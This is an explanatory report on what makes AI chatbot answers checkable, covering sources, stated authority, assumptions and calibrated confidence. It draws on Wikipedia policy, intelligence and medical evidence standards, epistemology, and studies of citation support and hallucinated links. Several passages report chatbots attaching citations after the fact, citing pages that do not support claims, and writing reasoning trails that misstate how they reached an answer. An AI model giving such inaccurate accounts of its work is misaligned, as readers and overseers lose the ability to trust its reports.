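# What makes an AI answer checkable: declared sources, stated authority, explicit assumptions and calibrated confidence

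## What a checkable answer contains, and where the criteria come from

AI chatbots answer questions in fluent prose that reads much the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Fact-checkers, researchers, courts and regulators have therefore asked for answers that readers can test. They often ask for four features: the answer's sources, who is responsible for those sources, the assumptions the answer depends on, and a degree of confidence. All four are meant to make claims checkable. A claim is a single statement that can be true or false, and it is checkable when a reader could confirm or refute it with reasonable effort from what the answer provides. How much the four features achieve is disputed.

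### One question, answered five ways

Suppose a voter in England asks a chatbot on 6 May 2026, the day before council elections, whether she needs photo ID to vote in person. The chatbot replies "Yes."

That is correct but nearly useless to anyone who doubts it, because they can only believe it or ask somewhere else. Voters who get this wrong may be unable to vote. *What photo ID do you need to vote in the UK*, an explainer from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports the Electoral Commission's estimate that around 16,000 people went to a polling station in the July 2024 general election and could not vote because they did not show an accepted ID. An identical "yes" would have misled a voter in Cardiff about the Welsh parliamentary election on 7 May, for which nobody needed ID.

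The answer could also name a source, as in "Yes, according to the voting guide on GOV.UK." A declared source is a document or dataset that the answer names as the basis of a claim. The voter can open the guide, *How to vote*, and read that people need photo ID in "some UK elections or referendums", with council elections in England on the list. The voter in Cardiff would see that Welsh parliament elections are not listed and could catch the mistake. An answer with a declared source can still lack citation support, meaning that the page does not back the claim, or citation faithfulness, meaning that the system got its answer elsewhere and attached the page afterwards. The voter can check support by reading the page, but she has no way to check faithfulness.

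The third answer adds that GOV.UK is the UK government's own website. This is stated authority, which is the information an answer gives about who backs a claim and what standing they have on the matter. *Showing ID when voting*, from Parliament's research service, the House of Commons Library, covers the same topic but carries a notice that nobody should rely on it as legal advice. Full Fact has no official role in the rules it explains. All three are good sources, but a voter with no time to open any of them can tell from a few words about each which to prefer if they conflict.

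The assumptions come next: "This assumes that you live in England and will vote in person in tomorrow's council election, under the rules in force on 6 May 2026." An explicit assumption is a stated premise that the answer depends on. The answer here could change if any of these premises were different. In Northern Ireland, voters have needed photo ID at every election since 2003. In Scotland, they need it only for elections to the UK Parliament and for petitions to recall an MP. In Wales, they also need it for police and crime commissioner elections, and in England for those as well as council elections, mayoral elections and local referendums.

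The date matters because the law is changing. The UK government's *Voter identification* (2026) sets out a plan to let people use a bank card as ID when they vote. The House of Commons Library thought the change unlikely to take effect before the end of 2026, and the bill was still at committee stage in the House of Lords when Lord Pack, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed *Amendment 251 to Representation of the People Bill*. So the answer to "Can I use my bank card as voter ID?" was "no" in May 2026 but may well be "yes" in a later year.

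Explicit assumptions are easier to check than the other features because the voter can check most of them without leaving the answer. She knows where she lives and what day it is. Chatbots do make mistakes here, too. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes ten weeks of putting the same questions to leading chatbots every day, during which several models presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

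The last addition is stated confidence, which is how sure the system says it is, in words or as a number. If the answer gives 98% confidence that she needs photo ID and 75% that her travel card counts (both figures are invented), she knows to look up the travel card before she leaves the house. The check is worthwhile because polling staff in England accept a 60+ Oyster card, the London travel pass for older people, but refuse the 18+ Student version.

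She cannot tell from one trip to the polling station whether the 75% confidence was well calibrated, because judging calibration takes a record of many answers. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated system gives claims 80% confidence, about 80% of them are true. A system can also abstain, which means declining to answer or replying "I don't know."

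### Accuracy, trustworthiness and trust

The bare "yes" was accurate but hard to check. When an answer gets the rule wrong but cites a page and names a date, a reader can easily check it and find the error. Full Fact assesses chatbots on factuality and, as a separate criterion, on what it calls transparency, which covers whether the chatbot cites good sources, communicates uncertainty, acknowledges limitations and distinguishes fact from opinion.

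Trustworthiness is a property of the system that produces the answers. Carina Newen, Emmanuel Müller and Albert Newen proposed in the philosophy journal *Topoi* in November 2025 that it should not be treated as a yes-or-no matter. According to AlphaGalileo's *Six Criteria for the Reliability of AI*, a research-news summary of their paper, they would profile each system on six dimensions: how well it performs its core task, how transparent its processes are, how uncertain its data and models are, how far it has a physical body, how far the user communicates with it, and how far it can have obligations to that user. Transparency and uncertainty here describe the system rather than its answers, so a chatbot could cite a source for every sentence even if nobody could trace how it produced any of them.

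Trust is an attitude of the reader, and readers can trust a bad system or distrust a good one. Albert Newen considers interpersonal trust in a chatbot dangerous because the chatbot has no obligation to the person who trusts it. Reliance is accepting an answer or acting on it, and overreliance is accepting a wrong one. A citation might raise trust without making the system more trustworthy, so experiments that measure only trust can't show whether citations improve trustworthiness.

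### Sources that a stranger can check

Institutions demanded these features of human authors before anyone demanded them of chatbots. Wikipedia did so because its authors are strangers, whose word counts for very little. Under its verifiability policy, as worded in April 2024, readers must be able to check that information comes from a reliable published source, and editors may not add a fact just because they are sure of it. Earlier, more provocative wording made the threshold for inclusion "verifiability, not truth".

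Wikipedia's policy requires a citation in the text for quotations and for anything that another editor has challenged or is likely to challenge. The cited source must state the information explicitly, and an editor may not combine several sources to reach a new conclusion. Whoever adds or restores material bears the burden of supporting it. Wikipedia's editors use the word "source" for the work, its author, the publication and the publisher, and consider all of these when judging reliability. Reliability also depends on the subject, so a respectable newspaper can be a good source on the arts but a poor one on medicine.

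Wikipedia's "verifiable" is a looser standard than "checkable at reasonable cost". Its policy doesn't allow editors to reject a source because it is expensive or hard to reach, so they can cite a print-only book or a document in a museum's archive, which somebody can check even if most readers never will.

The requirement of direct support mattered a great deal once newcomers began pasting in chatbot text. Wiki Education, an organisation that trains new Wikipedia editors, ran 3,078 articles from its programmes through an AI detector, which flagged 178. About half its staff then spent a month reading the flagged articles. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that more than two-thirds of them failed verification: a plausible sentence cited a real, relevant-looking source that did not contain the information. Only 7% had the fake sources that staff had expected. The staff could not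 tell whether the unsupported sentences were true. Because a detector had selected these articles, the share that failed does not carry over to chatbot answers in general, but the result does show that citing a real source does not guarantee that the source supports the claim.

Wiki Education has since built the lesson into its training. The organisation's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* describes an exercise in which new editors take a flagged passage, read the cited source and try to find the claim there. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that on 20 March 2026 Wikipedia's volunteers prohibited the use of language models to generate or rewrite article content, with some exceptions, on the ground that such text often violates core content policies. Editors may still take a model's suggestions on their own writing, provided that a human reviews them and the model adds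 no content of its own (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*).

### Assumptions and probabilities in intelligence reports

A Wikipedia reader can, at least in principle, open the source. A president who reads an intelligence report generally cannot question the informant, so the analyst has to describe the source well enough for the reader to weigh it. The US rules for doing this are in Intelligence Community Directive 203. The flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which preceded the 2003 war, used confidence language without explaining it, as the National Intelligence University recounts. That estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 prompted Congress to pass a law in 2004 under which reviewers evaluate how well intelligence products express uncertainty. The first version of the directive followed in 2007. The Office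 of the Director of National Intelligence replaced it with *Analytic Standards* (2015), which it has since amended.

ODNI expects analysts to identify their sources and to describe whatever affects their quality, including age, completeness, access, motive, expertise, possible bias and possible deception. This is stated authority, in far more detail than a chatbot user is likely to want. Analysts must also distinguish the underlying information from their assumptions and judgments. They need to state an assumption only when an argument depends on it or it fills a key gap in the information, and they must then explain what it would mean for the judgment if the assumption proved false. By that rule, the voting answer should have added that a voter in the Welsh parliamentary election needs no ID.

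For probabilities, analysts choose from a fixed vocabulary:

| Probability | Term | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

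ODNI also forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a "confidence level" in the same sentence, because likelihood is how probable an event is, while a confidence level describes the basis for the judgment: how much material there is, how good it is, and how well the analyst understands the topic. An analyst might call a coup 60% likely on excellent evidence or on one doubtful report. When a chatbot gives a claim 80%, that figure is a likelihood, since calibration compares it with how often such claims are true. Readers can't tell from the figure whether it rests on a statute or a forum post.

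Accuracy is a separate standard in the directive. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong, and to write precisely enough that someone can assess the accuracy of their judgments later. Each agency must also run a programme to review its products against the standards. Trained evaluators inside the agencies therefore do much of the checking, whereas Wikipedia leaves it to its readers.

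### Graded evidence in medicine

Medical reviewers have to justify their confidence line by line. More than 100 organisations, including the World Health Organization, use a system for this called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) explains how GRADE works in Cochrane reviews, which pool the studies on a medical question.

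Reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies generally starts at low. Reviewers then mark it down, usually by one level per problem, for risk of bias, unexplained disagreement between studies, patients or treatments that differ somewhat from those in question, imprecise results, and signs that unfavourable results went unpublished. They can also mark it up, for example when the effect is very large. They must document the reasons for their decisions.

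According to the definitions reprinted in *Nonpharmacological Treatment of Persistent Postconcussion Symptoms in Adults*, a "high" rating means that the reviewers are confident the estimate lies close to the true effect, and "very low" means that the true effect is likely to be substantially different from the estimate. The rating also determines how reviewers word a finding. Under the convention described in *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, a treatment "reduces" a risk at high certainty, "probably" reduces it at moderate certainty and "may" reduce it at low certainty. At very low certainty, reviewers call the effects very uncertain. The rating is similar to ODNI's confidence level, which is also an assessment of the evidence with no percentage attached.

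Schünemann and colleagues illustrate this with compression stockings on long flights, rating the certainty of the evidence separately for each outcome and giving the reason beside each rating. For blood clots without symptoms, nine studies with 2,637 passengers give a risk ratio of 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.26), and the certainty is high. For clots in surface veins, the risk ratio is 0.45, but the certainty is moderate because the interval, 0.18 to 1.13, includes a small increase in risk. For swelling, the certainty is low because the researchers used an unvalidated measure and did not blind the assessment.

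The table also states how many passengers it assumes would get a clot without stockings, so a reader can redo the sums. Multiplying 10 per 1,000 by 0.10 gives 1 per 1,000, as printed. For high-risk passengers, the table shows 20 per 1,000 falling to 2, with a range of 1 to 8. But 20 times the upper limit of 0.26 is about 5. The 8 comes from a starting risk of 30 per 1,000, the figure in the table's footnote. The error is small, and the stockings still appear effective. A reader can find it with a calculator because the ratio, the interval and the assumed risk are all reported.

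Such rigour has drawbacks. After 20 years of papers about GRADE, the guidance had become out of date and poorly organised, and *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) introduced a shorter restatement of the essentials.

### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

People who ask for these features in AI answers hold one of three positions, often without saying which. Some treat the features as necessary, so that an answer without them fails. Others treat them as sufficient, so that any answer with them passes. The more modest position is that the features are helpful. They improve a reader's chances of getting a good answer, but they are neither required for one nor proof of one.

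None of these means much without a stated purpose. One possible purpose is that the claim be true, which in the voting example depends on election law and not on anything on the screen. Another is that the reader be justified in accepting the claim, so that a voter who leaves her passport at home has a decent reason to, even if she turns out to be wrong. A third is that errors get found and corrected, whether by the voter, a fact-checker or the company that runs the chatbot.

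The same person can judge an answer differently for different purposes. A Wikipedia editor who deletes an unsourced sentence they privately believe clearly thinks a source is necessary for something other than truth. A person can also consistently require some of the four features and not others. For example, they could insist that an answer state which nation it assumes the voter lives in, but treat the percentage as optional.

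## Arguments about whether these features are necessary or sufficient

None of the four features is necessary if the only purpose is a true answer. The voter in England got a true "yes" with no source, assumption or percentage attached. The disagreement is about the other two purposes, which are to justify a reader in accepting an answer and to make sure someone catches the mistakes.

### Justified without being shown why

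Someone who reads 19°C on a thermometer can sensibly leave her coat at home, even though the reading comes with no explanation. Few people who use a calculator could explain how it finds a square root. It is reasonable to trust both devices because they are almost always right.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman turned this thought into a theory of justification in 1979. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), he held that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, and that a process is reliable if most of the beliefs it produces are true. Sight and memory are reliable in this sense, unlike wishful thinking and guesswork. Goldman didn't specify exactly what share of the beliefs must be true, only that it must be well above half and can be below 100%.

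In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) applies this view, known as reliabilism, to software. He holds that an algorithm's output is justified if the algorithm is reliable, even if no one can show how its internal workings produced it. *Grounds for trust* (2019) makes the same argument about scientists who believe the results of computer simulations. If the argument carries over to chatbots, a voter is justified in believing a bare "yes", with no citation, from a chatbot that is right about voting rules 98% of the time.

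The best-known objection is a story Laurence BonJour published in 1980. Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that clairvoyance exists or that he has it. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York City. He is right, and the process is reliable, but most people feel that he isn't justified in believing it. A voter who tries an unfamiliar chatbot is in much the same position, however good the chatbot is.

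Goldman later replied that people keep mental lists of processes they have found reliable or unreliable, and call a belief justified when it comes from a process on the reliable list. Clairvoyance may be on neither list, but it sounds like extra-sensory perception, which many people list as unreliable, and that would explain why they consider Norman's belief unjustified. This account easily justifies trusting a thermometer. It justifies trusting a chatbot only if somebody has measured how often the chatbot is right and the reader has some reason to know the result. So even a reader who wants no citations in the answer needs a published track record.

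A reader also has to decide which track record to use, which philosophers call the generality problem. Unlike a thermometer, a chatbot does many jobs. It might be right on 95% of all questions, 85% of questions about UK voting rules and 60% of those about Wales (the figures are invented), and an answer about voting in Wales belongs to all three groups. If the answer states an assumption such as "you are voting in Wales", the reader at least knows that the 60% applies. A new model also has no track record to use. For human experts without one, the forum post *Evaluating expertise* recommends a "clear box" assessment, which examines the properties that would make them accurate instead of their past predictions.

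In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2025) grants that language models pass on information reliably, but notes that other people worked out the reasons for it beforehand. Hila worries that if everyone in a society accepts reliable answers and stops learning the reasons, fewer people will be able to work out such reasons in future, or to judge them. This is a philosophical argument, not a measurement, and it gives no reason to doubt the answers models give today. Printing reasons under an answer may not help, since people can skip them.

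Reliabilism is therefore a good argument against requiring these features everywhere. The argument is strongest for systems that do a narrow task and have a stable, published track record, and much weaker for a general chatbot that its maker replaces every few months.

### Claims that somebody could prove wrong

Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google make the opposite demand in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), which discusses AI agents that seek out and spread information without sustained human input. One of their three conditions for trusting such an agent is that it must structure its claims so that somebody could prove them wrong, which they call falsifiability.

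To meet that condition, Marchal and colleagues would require an agent to be able to produce an audit trail on request, showing the evidence behind a conclusion, how the agent reached it, which tools it used and how it checked its material. A user could also ask how much weight it gave to conflicting evidence. The agent should state when its conclusion would no longer hold, just as the voting answer would not hold for somebody in Cardiff. Marchal and colleagues compare all this to the methods section of a scientific paper. A short answer without an audit trail can still meet the condition, as long as the system could supply one if asked.

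In a footnote, Marchal and colleagues side with Goldman's reliabilism, accepting that an AI system need not understand truth to give justified outputs so long as it reliably tracks it. They still want falsifiability because they expect that developers will never eliminate failure entirely, and people need a way to find the failures that remain. A 98% record may justify a voter in believing an answer, but it doesn't help them find the 2% of answers that are wrong. Separating these two purposes resolves much of the apparent conflict with Durán.

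Marchal and colleagues partly concede two replies. The first is that detailed explanations take effort to read, and merely having one can give readers misplaced confidence (the experiments on readers come later in this report). The second is that the trail may be false, because today's models often write plausible reasoning that does not reflect how they reached the answer. A faithful trail would therefore depend on advances in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

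A third reply is that the bare "yes" was already falsifiable, since anyone could refute it with one look at GOV.UK. An audit trail mostly reduces the time refutation takes, possibly by days for a claim that draws on forty documents.

### Who stands behind the answer

Another argument for necessity rests on accountability rather than accuracy. In the forum essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), the pseudonymous writer TsviBT argues that people stake some of their reputation on what they assert. Others can keep track of how often they are right, ask what they meant, cross-examine them and trace a rumour to its source. TsviBT thinks that nobody can answer for a language model's text in this way. Worse, its unsourced claims "masquerade as consensus", so readers take them for common knowledge.

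The essay mainly criticizes people who publish chatbot text as if someone had written it, and that criticism is persuasive. A colleague who forwards a page of chatbot text without checking it has vouched for claims they don't know to be true. Someone who asks a chatbot a question already knows that no person wrote the answer. They can also ask follow-up questions, though the replies may be newly made up rather than the actual grounds for the original answer.

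One response is that a source can pass on knowledge without being a speaker in the full sense. According to *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025), a chatbot might lack the intentions that real assertion requires and still produce "quasi-assertions". Readers might learn from these as long as some earlier state of information reliably causes them. In one example from the paper, an employee and a computer make identical announcements over an airport loudspeaker. If the employee's announcement counts as an assertion, the computer's arguably does too.

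The party accountable for a statement doesn't have to be whatever produces the words. Passengers who hear an airport announcement know whose airport they are in and where to complain if they miss their flight. This fits the argument of *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) that a language model inherits the artefacts of human testimony without the standing of someone who testifies, while review and correction may become possible once a person or institution takes up the output. A newspaper that prints a chatbot's answer under its own name becomes accountable for it. Whether the company that runs the chatbot is also accountable is a matter for the courts.

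The paper also predicts that training will preserve the general patterns of a practice more consistently than who said a particular thing. If so, a model could learn to write like an encyclopedia without retaining the sources for its claims, which is a reason to have it look sources up instead of recalling them.

Newen, Müller and Newen separate performance from accountability in their six-dimension profile. The performance dimension also covers whether anyone assesses and guarantees quality, which is close to what a reliabilist wants to know. The dimension for obligations to the user is closer to TsviBT's concern. AlphaGalileo reports that they mean the profile to apply to people, institutions and ordinary machines as well as AI, and that they find current systems such as ChatGPT and self-driving cars severely deficient in most dimensions.

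A thermometer would score well on performance and zero on obligations, and its users would have no reason to object. So the six dimensions can't all be requirements, and how much each one matters must depend on what a person uses the system for.

### Choosing whom to believe

Even when a chatbot names somebody, for most questions the reader can't judge that person's evidence. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that this is normal and rational. He believed that relativity was correct and that smoking caused lung cancer. He didn't have the evidence for either claim, but he had good reasons to believe that other people had good reasons for accepting them.

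Hardwig thought that anyone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. He even said that a patient whose doctors disagree should not read up on the problem and make his own diagnosis. His view counts against defining a good answer as one whose evidence the reader can personally evaluate.

But deference is sound only if the chain of people relying on one another ends with someone who has the evidence. For example, a chatbot may rely on a web page that relies on a government department, which knows the rules. When a chatbot says "experts agree" without naming any, the reader cannot tell whether the chain ends with anyone who has the evidence. Stating the authority lets her see who is at the end of the chain.

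Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between experts who disagree: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other experts' appraisals, signs of self-interest or bias, and track records.

Experts' arguments are the hardest for a novice to use, because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning only people in the field can tell whether they are true. A novice can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other answers none. Goldman warns against reading much into speed and polish, since a well-coached witness has both. Chatbots also answer quickly and fluently on every subject, including those they get wrong.

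A source's interests are easier to find out, and they matter. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies. An answer that briefly says who paid for a study lets the reader take this into account. If it gives only a link, she has to open the paper and find the funding statement herself.

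Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can use them without sharing the expert's knowledge, because esoteric claims can become easy to check later. Almost nobody in 2000 could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can look up and see. People who keep getting such things right must know something. The same method works on chatbots when their answers include dates and definite predictions, but not when the answers are too vague to turn out false.

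### What a citation is worth

The claim that these features are sufficient is weaker than the claim that they are necessary, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions and gets 80% of them right. It attaches citations to 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. That gives 720 correct answers and 60 wrong ones with citations, so an answer with a citation has a 92% chance (720 in 780) of being correct.

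Now suppose the developer trains the chatbot to cite something whenever it can, and wrong answers get citations as often as correct ones. The chance that an answer with a citation is correct falls back to 80%, the same as before the reader saw the citation, and she can't tell from the screen that this has happened.

Finally, suppose that she follows the citations, and that 95% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones survive her check.

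| Answers | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Cited, if 90% of correct and 30% of wrong answers have citations | 720 | 60 | 92% |
| Cited, if 90% of both have citations | 720 | 180 | 80% |
| The same 900 cited answers, after a check that they survive | 684 | 18 | 97% |

This is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. The odds that an answer is correct start at 4 to 1. Evidence multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how often the evidence appears with correct answers divided by how often it appears with wrong ones. For the informative citation the ratio is 90/30, or 3, so the odds become 12 to 1. For the uninformative citation it is 90/90, or 1, so the odds stay at 4 to 1. For the check it is 95/10, or 9.5, so the odds become 38 to 1.

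A citation can be good evidence before anyone opens it, but only while the system is worse at finding citations for false claims than for true ones. This difference depends on the system and can change with the next update. Readers who check the citation rely far less on this difference. The 18 wrong answers that survive the check include any whose source is itself mistaken, because checking only whether the page contains the claim can't catch those. The same calculation applies to stated confidence. If a chatbot says "95% sure" as often when it is wrong as when it is right, the figure doesn't help the reader judge whether an answer is correct.

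The example also shows that a citation isn't necessary for an answer to be correct. When wrong answers have fewer citations, 220 answers have none, and 80 of those are correct. A reader who rejected every uncited answer would avoid 140 errors but lose 80 correct answers. That rule might be sensible for drug doses, where errors can be dangerous, but too strict for a pub quiz.

Goldman used the same reasoning to show when a second expert's agreement adds no evidence to the first's. Suppose X believes a claim, and Y is just as likely to agree with X when the claim is false as when it is true. The likelihood ratio for Y's agreement is then 1, whether Y follows X always or only 40% of the time. Goldman calls Y a "non-discriminating reflector", and even a thousand followers like Y add no evidence beyond X's own belief. Y's agreement counts only if Y might have caught an error that X missed, perhaps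 by running a separate experiment or testing X's reasons.

If a chatbot cites a press release and four news articles that rewrote it, the reader has only one independent source. Saying where each source got its information would be more useful than adding a sixth citation. Similarly, two chatbots that agree may have learned from the same web pages.

### The cost of checking

On these figures, opening the citation helps much more than seeing it. This is the best argument for the "merely helpful" view, that the features matter because they make checking easier.

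*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation of AI advice helps only to the extent that the person receiving it can use it to verify the advice. Helping here means that the person and the AI system do better together than either would alone.

Fok and Weld give the example of a maze. A person told only that there is a way through must trust the AI system blindly or solve the maze herself. If the system also draws the path, she can trace it with a finger to see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, for which finding a solution may take exponentially long but checking one is quick.

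In the maze example, a path that runs through a wall proves that the explanation is bad, but there may still be another way out. An explanation also has to fit the question. If someone asks which of three exits is nearest, a path to one exit is almost useless, because they need the shortest path to each. Similarly, a chatbot that recommends "the cheapest" broadband deal and links only to that deal leaves out the other prices the user needs to check the claim.

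Fok and Weld tabulate 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together beat either alone. In the other 24 they found no clear benefit from the explanations, most of which described how the system had reached its decision. Fok and Weld classified the results themselves, so the split is only suggestive, but it fits the Bayes example.

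They also conclude that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. If a chatbot recalled the photo ID rule from training and found the GOV.UK page afterwards, the citation is unfaithful, but the voter can still use it to confirm that she needs ID. Faithfulness matters more to an auditor trying to predict how the chatbot will behave next month.

One of their calculations turns reliabilism on its head. Imagine an AI system that is right only 10% of the time but always gives an explanation good enough to show whether it is right. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, accepts the correct answers and works out the rest, and reaches 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%. Blake goes from 50% to 55% in the same way. Just as a good enough record can make checking unnecessary, cheap enough checking can make a poor record tolerable. (The sum leaves out the time spent reading nine bad answers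 in ten.)

Whether an answer is worth checking usually depends on how long the check takes. Suppose that a wrong answer would waste an hour of the voter's time, and that her check catches 90% of errors. If the chatbot is wrong 20% of the time, checking saves her an average of 0.20 × 0.90 × 60 minutes, or about 11 minutes, ignoring the few true answers she would wrongly reject. That justifies a three-minute look at a linked page but not a half-hour search through legislation. If the chatbot is wrong only 2% of the time, checking saves about a minute, so even reading the linked page takes too long. As chatbots improve, it can therefore become rational to check less, and any feature that depends on checking has to become quicker to use or apply to higher stakes.

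Software could do some of the checking. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes a "does the paper actually say that?" button, which would show a claim beside the relevant quotation. It also describes a more ambitious tool that would flag misleading rhetoric and citations in everything a person reads. For an hour's reading, Forethought assumes 30 pages of 20 sentences, with five calls to a model per sentence and 1,000 tokens (fragments of words) per call. Those 3 million tokens would have cost at least $1 and perhaps hundreds of dollars at December 2025 prices. Few people would pay that for everything they read, but thousands of readers could share one check of a popular article. They would also have to trust the checker, so its track record would matter.

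An easier approach is to put the evidence in the answer. The forum post *Designing AI factual claims for "easy verification"*, by Ray, proposes that a chatbot should find a primary source and answer with an exact quotation from it, long enough for the reader to judge what it means. The chatbot would name the author, and one click would open the full document with the passage highlighted. A simple program would confirm that the quotation matches the source. The chatbot's own inferences would carry a separate label.

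If the voter asked about photo ID, such a chatbot would show her the sentence from GOV.UK with the list of elections beneath it, and she could check it in seconds without leaving the page. Fok and Weld give the same kind of case, a highlighted passage from a trusted source that answers a factual question, as a rare example of an AI explanation that allows verification. The scheme would also make it harder for a chatbot to cite a real source that doesn't contain the claim, a failure Wiki Education's staff kept finding, because there would be no passage to quote. A chatbot could still quote a page that is out of date or wrong.

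The main limitation is that somebody must already have written the answer down. A commenter on the post pointed out that quotation can't replace explanation, synthesis or original reasoning, and Ray agreed that these are most of what people want from language models. For these, he suggested that a model write the explanation from retrieved sources, check each claim against them, and keep the sources displayed beside the text. Copyright is another obstacle. A second commenter reported that the standing instructions for Anthropic's Claude app limited quotations to under 15 words and one per source. The sentence that settles the photo ID question might fit within that limit, but the list of elections would not.

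## Tests of whether cited sources support the claims

A reader can open a cited page to check whether it supports a claim. To measure how often a system's citations support its claims, researchers repeat this check on thousands of citations, usually using a language model to read the pages.

### Counting supported claims

A person or program splits the answer into claims and pairs each claim with its citations. A judge then reads each cited page and decides whether it supports the claim. These judgments give two scores. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim.

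Here is how an invented answer to the English voter would score:

| Claim in the answer | Citations | Citations that support it | Claim supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| You need photo ID to vote in person in council elections in England | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| A passport counts | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| A 60+ Oyster card counts | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| An 18+ Student Oyster card does not count | 2 | 0 | No |
| Voters in Northern Ireland have needed photo ID since 2003 | 0 | 0 | No |

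Three of the five claims have support, so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations are good, so precision is 67%. Neither score reflects that all five claims are true.

Either score is easy to inflate on its own. A chatbot that makes five claims and cites a supporting page for only one has 100% precision but 20% recall. Many pages support only part of a claim, and Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) give half credit for partial support in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*. If an answer has one fully supported sentence, one partly supported sentence and one with no citation, its precision is 1.5 out of 2, or 75%, and its recall is 1.5 out of 3, or 50%.

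An answer can also score well by citing sources for details that the question didn't ask about. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about how long a character called Gabby spends in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer has five citations for the words "novel" and "the choice", but none for "three months", the part that answers the question.

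In 2023, Rashkin and colleagues defined the Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) standard, which generated text meets if people can verify it against the sources it names. That same year, Gao and colleagues published ALCE, a benchmark for citations placed within answers. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch report in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) that even the best models on ALCE lacked complete citation support half the time. Audits of consumer products, such as DeepTRACE, measure citation support in much the same way.

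### Four ways a citation can fail

| Failure | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | A link to a GOV.UK page that nobody ever published | Request the page |
| The source does not support the claim | A page about Berlin's nightlife, cited for Berlin being the capital of Germany | Read the page |
| The system did not use the source | A model recalls the photo ID rule from training, then looks for a page to attach | Experiment on the system |
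| The source is wrong | An old leaflet that tells English voters they need no ID | Compare it with other sources |

Citation recall and precision measure whether the cited sources support the claims. A system gets full marks on both if it accurately repeats an outdated leaflet, or if it finds a supporting page for a claim it had already generated. A claim that cites a nonexistent page should count as unsupported, but a benchmark that excludes pages it can't download will miss the error.

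### Links that lead nowhere

Rao and colleagues checked whether the links in AI answers work. They took the answers that ten models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave to the 100 research tasks in *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025). They also collected 168,021 links from three models answering expert-written questions in 32 fields. Their software requested each page and, if the request failed, looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. They classed dead links with an archived copy as stale and the other dead links as hallucinated, assuming those pages had never existed.

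On the research tasks, 5.4% to 18.5% of links were dead and 3.0% to 13.3% were hallucinated, depending on the model. On the expert questions, the share of dead links was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share varied by field, from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. In healthcare, 17.4% of Claude's links were dead, which is worrying because people use medical answers to make decisions about their health.

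Rao and colleagues' hallucination rates are safer to treat as estimates than as lower bounds, which is what the paper calls them. This is because a real page counts as hallucinated if the archive never saved it, as they acknowledge in a footnote. The abstract gives 53,090 links for the ten models, but the counts listed for each model add up to 23,269.

In the paper's comparison of product types, research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models that do a simpler search. But the comparison included only two agents, and Google's supplied 11,309 of their 15,430 links. Google's agent invented 13.3% of its links, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%, below the average for the simpler systems. The problem may therefore be with one product rather than research agents in general.

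Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues wrote an 83-line program that tests a link, and let three models use it while answering. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked it or required payment. When the researchers tried 600 of those in a real browser, 11% were dead, which would add one or two percentage points to the final rates. The models also have to act on the results, and GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, kept proposing links that the program had already flagged.

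### Support in long research reports

A working link may lead to a page that doesn't contain the claim. Du and colleagues tested for this on their 100 tasks, written by specialists in 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted each statement with its link and merged duplicates. Software then downloaded the linked page, and Gemini judged whether the page supported the statement.
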